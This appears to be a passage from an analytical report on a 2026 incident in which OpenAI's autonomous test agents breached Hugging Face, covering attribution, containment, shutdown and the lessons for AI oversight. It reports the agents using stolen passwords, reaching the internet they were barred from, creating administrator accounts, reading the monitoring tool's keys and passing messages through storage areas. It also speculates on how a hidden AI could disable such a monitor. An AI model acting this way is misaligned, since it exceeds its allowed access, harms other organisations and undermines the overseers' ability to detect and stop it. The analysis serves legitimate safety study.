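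Attribution was slow for a different reason. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose model the agent ran on. It reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files their agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

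The two companies quickly worked out what had happened once they shared information, because the agents had left passwords and server names behind. An AI trying to frame someone else would have chosen what evidence to leave. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For about a week, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible, and OpenAI did not yet know that it had a reason to check. A government that retaliated quickly could have hit the wrong country, as governments do in Clymer's story.

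Both companies were able to start containing the agents before they had traced the incident to its source. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before it knew where they came from. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, before it had linked the tests to Hugging Face. Stopping every copy took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use.

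Luck also helped Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face therefore faced a much weaker group for the last day and a half, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would have coped with the full group.

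### What people could still do

People kept nearly all their power over the agents throughout. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them without the drastic measures that RAND considered for an AI that had spread worldwide. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the staff had locked away the research models, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

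OpenAI also kept ExploitGym switched off and did not automatically allow even its less risky hacking tests to resume. It was able to carry out a shutdown and did so despite some disruption to its own research. This was possible partly because no hospital or ministry depended on an unreleased research model.

An event on 19 July suggested how that capacity might erode. Agents read 956 stored passwords and keys on OpenAI's network, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. These agents were only trying to solve a test, but an AI that wanted to stay hidden could have tried to use such keys to stop the tool from detecting it before doing anything else.

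The case offers some support for the theory that hidden AIs might expose themselves early, long before they could win. Large numbers probably make this more likely. If each of 1,200 agents had, say, a one in 1,000 chance of doing something conspicuous on a given day, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so is:

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70 percent

Karnofsky's argument treats large numbers as an advantage for AIs, and these agents did accomplish things together that one agent probably couldn't have. But their combined traffic also crashed the server on 4 July. The incident is only limited evidence about covert takeovers, though, because the agents were not weighing a takeover against the risk of discovery. A scheming AI that knew it was too weak to win would have had more reason to be careful. If OpenAI needed 11 days to notice agents that hardly tried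 to hide from people, it would probably have needed longer to notice agents that tried to.

The case is better evidence that an incident people recognise can change what they do. OpenAI wants the monitor it introduced afterwards to cover every model that can use tools, including those in training and testing. It says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Wijk and colleagues' own work was a partial model for this. OpenAI did not pay them and gave them many unredacted records, but it chose the dates they could examine. Their remit did not cover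 whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The alert in June did not stop the tests, and the crash in July stopped them for only about two days. The strongest measures came after the agents had harmed another company and that company had told the public. An AI that did damage only inside its developer's own network might not have provoked as strong a response.

According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but such a list can include only what someone noticed. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet, and on 26 May some of them used other people's passwords to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the forbidden internet access around then, yet agents were still reaching the internet in June. They were numerous,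 conspicuous and persistent enough for someone to catch them eventually. A single agent that used one stolen password and then did nothing else suspicious might never have been noticed.
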